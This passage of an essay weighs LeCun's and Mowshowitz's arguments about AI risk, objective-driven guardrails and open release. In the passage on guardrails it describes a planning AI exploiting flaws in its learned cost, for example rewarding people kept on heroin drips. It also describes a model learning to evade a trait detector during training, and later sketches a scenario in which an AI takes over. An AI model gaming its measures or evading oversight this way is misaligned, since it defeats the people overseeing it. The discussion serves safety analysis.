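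Byrnes then asks how engineers would make such a system kind. LeCun suggests making its intrinsic cost low when it perceives joy in nearby people or receives their praise. LeCun gives no procedure for this, so Byrnes invents one, which he admits may not be what LeCun has in mind. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from a robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a neural network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost.

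A system could score very well on that measure by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, so that they thanked it deliriously. Byrnes argues that the frozen network would rate this outcome highly. He doesn't claim that this particular outcome would happen, but he sees no strong reason to expect the system to avoid everything like it.

The network also has to judge situations unlike any that the raters saw, and the critic has to estimate costs for plans unlike any the system has tried. Engineers already struggle to make neural networks reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Planning makes this harder, because the system searches for low costs and will tend to find cases where the network or the critic has wrongly assigned one. In one of Byrnes's examples, a system that scores well by watching films of happy people finds that certain odd visual textures score even better, and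 ends up playing them on a loop. Hard-wiring the network would not prevent this, because it would fix the mistake in place.

Mowshowitz described a related danger in "AI #129", where he discussed a technique from the AI company Anthropic for detecting and adjusting character traits inside a language model. He warned that using such a detector during training may teach the model to do the unwanted thing without setting off the detector. Byrnes was writing about planning rather than training, but in both cases the system gets better results by finding what the safety measure misses.

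Byrnes anticipates the reply that LeCun's paper is a vision and that every module in it needs more work. He compares the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that has only a few vague sentences on whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should settle that question before continuing with the rest. His technical argument doesn't require going that far, because robots with limited abilities, well short of a new species, could help researchers learn how to write better costs.

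### Refining guardrails, and the evidence so far

LeCun expects engineers to refine guardrails as they refined turbojets. Objective-driven AI has an advantage here, as the reader who compared it to a self-driving car recognised. When plan C goes wrong, engineers can see that the predicted harm was zero and conclude that the world model was at fault rather than the guardrail. If the system had correctly predicted people on a heroin drip and scored that outcome favourably, they would know to change the scoring. Finding the fault is harder in a language model that has no separate prediction and score to inspect.

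The advantage is smaller than a diagram of separate modules suggests. The cost module receives a learned representation of what will happen to people, not a description in English, and engineers may not know what all the numbers in it stand for. Some guardrails are also much easier to define than others. For "Don't run people over," a car can measure fairly well whether its predicted path crosses a person's. Submission to human instruction is harder to define, since people give vague and conflicting orders, and a system might obey an instruction to the letter while defeating its purpose. Byrnes doubts that engineers could easily patch the cost module of a highly capable system, even if they could reproduce the failure on their own computers, because the system would go on to search for other errors.

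Engineers have long used model-predictive control to make machines plan under limits, and its proven record is the best practical evidence in LeCun's favour. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun proposed extending it to industrial processes, medical treatment and the design of chemical compounds, using a predictive model to work out which changes would produce a desired result (LeCun and Manyika). In many such uses, engineers can specify exactly what they want, such as a particular energy level in a compound. Success there would support his planning method but would provide little evidence about whether anyone can specify empathy.

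Researchers are also building the learned world models that LeCun's larger plan needs. He favours models that predict an abstract representation of what comes next instead of every pixel, an approach described in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. In 2026 he and four colleagues published one called LeWorldModel, which learns from raw images. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) cites it and another 2026 paper titled "Predictive but not plannable". That phrase describes a problem for LeCun's safety argument, because a model can predict ordinary events well and still mislead a planner searching for unusual ones.

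*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) reports rapid progress with world models, including in robotics and self-driving cars, but concludes that "major gaps remain" between current systems and human intelligence. It calls for models that can plan at several levels of detail and learn by acting in the world. This work is mainly relevant to whether objective-driven AI can become capable. To test its guardrails, researchers would have to compare the harm a system predicts from its chosen plans with the harm those plans actually cause, because a world model that is accurate about most plans may still be wrong about the one the system chooses. They would have to repeat the comparison as the system became better at searching for plans.

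## Is today's AI too weak to justify worry or limits on open release?

Objective-driven AI is a design that nobody has finished building. LeCun argues more simply that today's AI is too limited to be worth fearing. If he is right, researchers can take their time over safety, and companies can release their models openly without much risk.

### From "preposterous" to "complete B.S."

LeCun has used much the same words for years. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he found the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In a January 2024 interview, published that February, TIME asked him about the word "preposterous", and he defended it. He also said that human-level AI was "not just around the corner". He thought researchers would first have to build something about as intelligent as a cat, and that they were still very far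 from doing so.

LeCun compared AI to a cat again in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, had just resigned, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike wrote that people urgently needed to figure out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that they would first need "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He said that Leike's urgency reflected "an extremely distorted view of reality" and that it was no wonder colleagues had pushed the group aside. He estimated that AI would take years to become as smart as a cat and more years to become as smart as a person.

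In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal asked Yann LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. TechSpot reported that he answered, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S."

LeCun's cat remark is about timing and at most justifies waiting. His answer to the Journal claims much more, because the question was about what AI will become. The weakness of present systems can't support that answer, since LeCun expects machines to match people eventually.

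### What a cat has that a language model lacks

LeCun gives technical reasons for comparing AI with a cat. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, which summarises the Journal interview. Before it jumps, a cat can judge whether it will reach a shelf. A language model has learned mainly from text, including people's descriptions of jumping. LeCun told TIME that such models can't really reason, can't plan anything unlike what they were trained on, and have nothing like the part of the brain that people and animals use for working memory. He blamed their "really stupid mistakes" on a lack of common sense.

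LeCun supported this with a calculation. Developers train a large language model on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, at roughly two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes of data a second.

- Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes
- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

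The child has therefore taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the model's text. The interviewer objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child learns only basic facts about space and objects from sight. LeCun replied that most human knowledge consists of such basic facts, which people never write down.

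He may be right about that, but the calculation doesn't prove it. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches somebody cook. Children born blind acquire common sense without any of this visual data. The figures show that text is a small part of what people take in, but not how much of the rest a machine needs.

LeCun extended the argument to the methods companies use to improve a language model after its initial training. In December 2025, on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he described the usual recipe as more text, more synthetic data, thousands of people to teach the system and new tweaks to reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. He said of this path to superintelligence, "It's just never going to work." By then he was comparing AI with dogs, and he called reaching dog-level intelligence the hardest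 problem in the field.

### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz answered LeCun's house-cat remark in half a sentence of *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), his post on the resignations. The post quotes LeCun among people who welcomed the resignations or dismissed the team's work. Mowshowitz introduces him as one of those who consider the matter "a problem for Future Earth" and "think Claude Opus is dumber than a cat". Claude Opus was then Anthropic's strongest model.

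This is mockery, and LeCun had already answered it in the same post about the cat, where he warned readers not to confuse a model's superhuman store of knowledge with intelligence. Mowshowitz didn't argue that the distinction was wrong, or that a system with enough knowledge is dangerous whether or not it is intelligent.

Mowshowitz makes a better argument in the rest of *OpenAI: Exodus*, though he doesn't direct it at LeCun. He feared that OpenAI would handle far more capable systems irresponsibly when they came, not that it was about to destroy the world with something in its laboratory. He pointed out that even insiders could not tell when those systems would come. OpenAI had promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years, and had not kept the promise. If the problem takes years of work, a company that waits for a machine as smart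 as a cat may start too late. LeCun would need to show that there will be enough time between the warning and the danger to finish the work, and his estimate of "years" is too vague to show that.

Mowshowitz also agreed with LeCun about the models of the time. In *AI #64* (2024), published a few days before the cat remark, he told the economics writer Noah Smith that people could treat GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, as safe. He wanted light rules for existing AI and stricter ones for sufficiently advanced models. Evidence that GPT-4 was no smarter than a cat would therefore have changed little in his argument.

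He is not known to have replied directly to either the TIME or the Journal interview. One likely reason is that *AI #64* also lists LeCun among people whose bad takes "need not be answered" unless they are central to the debate or unusually helpful.

### What AI has achieved since 2024

In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that AI systems "can't invent new things" and would more or less regurgitate public data. He meant the systems of that time and said that future ones were "a different story". In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have copied the proofs from their training text. AI systems have since proved results that professional mathematicians had left open.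 These results are strong evidence against any general claim that AI cannot reason.

Proofs of this kind also take some planning, because a solver has to choose a many-step approach before knowing whether it will work. This planning involves symbols rather than objects, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can plan only what it has trained on.

LeCun could reply that a modern AI system is more than a language model, since developers give the model tools and train it further by reward. That would defend a narrow claim about text prediction, but not what he said in December 2025, when he included further training and reinforcement learning in the recipe he said would never work. The recipe has not produced superintelligence, so his prediction could still come true, but it has taken AI much further than his comparison with a cat suggested.

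LeCun considers physical common sense the main gap in today's AI, and success in mathematics doesn't test it. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him telling Fridman that people would not achieve it "with the type of LLMs that we are working with today". Success in mathematics also doesn't show whether a system can remember and build on its experience over months. Driverless taxis are some evidence that machines can cope with a messy physical world, but their makers built them for one job, and driving a taxi is far from matching what a cat can do in an unfamiliar house.

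The physical gap LeCun describes would hinder some dangerous actions more than others. A system that doesn't understand how a cup falls could still break into computers, deceive people or pay them to act for it, but replacing people altogether would be harder. In September 2023 Mowshowitz described a conventional kind of takeover, in which AI gains power much as a very capable person would and then sets up infrastructure to survive without humanity. Surviving without humanity would mean running power stations and factories, so the gap is a real obstacle to that step. It is a smaller obstacle to permanent loss of control, because people could still do the physical work under an AI's direction.

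LeCun has not softened his view. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he had a low opinion of current AI but saw huge potential for it to help science in areas such as materials. In July he still considered language models a dead end.

### The case for open release

LeCun's low opinion of current models is one reason he thinks companies can safely publish them. He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found the AI systems of the time did not make it easier for ill-intentioned people to plan a biological attack. He told TIME that such people could find on Google anything these systems could tell them.

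LeCun's case for open release doesn't rest only on today's AI being weak, though. When asked whether open release would still be right as AI approached human level, he said his "first-order answer" was yes. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and thinks it would be intolerable for a few companies on the American West Coast to control them. Wikipedia works because people everywhere contribute to it, and he thinks they would help adapt AI to their own languages and values only if the platform were open. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

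LeCun argued that openness protects against misuse of more capable systems because it speeds up progress and so keeps "the bad guys" behind. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies can restrain violent people because they have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were open. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI was. The comparison shows that a society can survive when dangerous tools are widely available, but future AI might give its owner the means to kill millions, which no gun does.

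LeCun argued for openness in a five-minute statement to the US Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023. Mowshowitz replied in that week's roundup, calling open release "the worst thing you can do" and complaining that LeCun had repeated standard talking points without addressing the reasons against it. His main reason is that anyone who obtains a published model can cheaply remove its safety training, and the developer cannot take the copies back. LeCun had also said that openness would help the United States develop tools "faster than our adversary", to which Mowshowitz replied that the adversary could copy whatever was released.

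That is a good answer to the argument about speed. If publishing a model helps everybody, it doesn't by itself widen anyone's lead. To stay ahead, the country that publishes must have some other advantage, such as more computing power or quicker adoption, and it would also have that advantage with closed models. Mowshowitz credited LeCun with supporting international safety standards and accepting that some models should stay closed. So their disagreement is partly about which models those are, which LeCun's statement didn't specify.

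A reader of the roundup corrected the impression that Meta had simply given away its first Llama model, noting that LeCun told senators later in the hearing that it was not open source. Meta had barred commercial use, vetted who could download the model and reserved it for researchers and academics. LeCun's prepared statement had praised openness at length without saying that Llama was open source, and the reader thought this could easily confuse people. Meta's first release was therefore a compromise between open and closed, but the weights leaked online within about a week.

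Mowshowitz and LeCun came closer to a real exchange in May 2024. The investor Vinod Khosla had said that publishing the most advanced models was bad for national security, and another investor accused him of just protecting his stake in OpenAI. LeCun accepted that Khosla's concern was genuine, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #64*, called him "importantly better" for doing so. LeCun argued that powerful open models would get round China's internet censorship and destabilise its government. Mowshowitz agreed that this was an important potential advantage, but thought that less advanced models would be enough to achieve it, and that China's government could still run its own censored versions of the best ones.

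LeCun also argued that Chinese engineers could quickly catch up without American help. Mowshowitz wrote that he had "yet to see evidence of this" and saw no reason to make it easier for them. LeCun was largely right about their ability, as Chinese companies now publish some of the strongest open models in the world. They may have learned from American releases, so their success doesn't show that openness did no harm. But American limits alone would no longer keep powerful models from the public.

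Mowshowitz favoured limits on open release that stopped short of a ban. In *AI #65* (2024) he supported most of SB 1047, a California bill aimed at models more capable than any then released. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable steps against any they found. They could still have published the weights, and would not have had to be able to shut down a model that had left their control. As he read the draft, though, a company could call its own model a derivative of a published one of the same size, and so pass its legal duties to the original developer. To fix this flaw, which mattered for open release, he proposed making a company responsible once it had used more than a set amount of computing power on further training. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

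### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun suspects some support for such limits is self-interested. In October 2023 he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to favour their own firms. Large companies can afford tests and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a rule against publishing weights would hurt competitors that give their models away.

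Mowshowitz is not known to have replied to this charge directly. He had answered the general accusation a month earlier, in the roundup that covered the Senate statement, after a Politico article raised the possibility of regulatory capture in Britain. He asked readers how much sense it makes for companies to seek favourable rules by warning "that their products might kill everyone on Earth". Elsewhere in the roundup, he wrote that corporations would surely play down their products' risks.

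His answer is weaker than it sounds, because a company can warn that AI will become dangerous and also say that only careful developers, such as itself, should build it. Economists call alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups who gained from bans on selling alcohol. The investor Martin Casado, an opponent of SB 1047, applied the phrase to the signatories of a warning about extinction. The three executives could be sincere and still prefer rules that suited them.

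Later reporting on lobbying favours Mowshowitz more. In *AI #64* he discussed a Politico article about a campaign, led by IBM and LeCun's employer Meta, to block strict safety rules in Washington. He noted that Google and OpenAI had said they were open to regulation but had not spent money to bring it about. The reporting shows that commercial interests were involved on LeCun's side as well, though it came half a year after his charge and doesn't settle what the three executives wanted in 2023.

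Mowshowitz was himself inconsistent about motives. In the same issue he complained that it was almost always supporters of open models who accused their opponents of arguing for profit. A week later, in *AI #65*, he was pleased that Politico had "properly identified" open-source advocates as "Silicon Valley pursuing its business interests". Neither accusation helps to establish whether a published model could help cause a catastrophe. LeCun's charge also does not account for Hinton and Bengio, who give similar warnings and have no leading AI company to protect.
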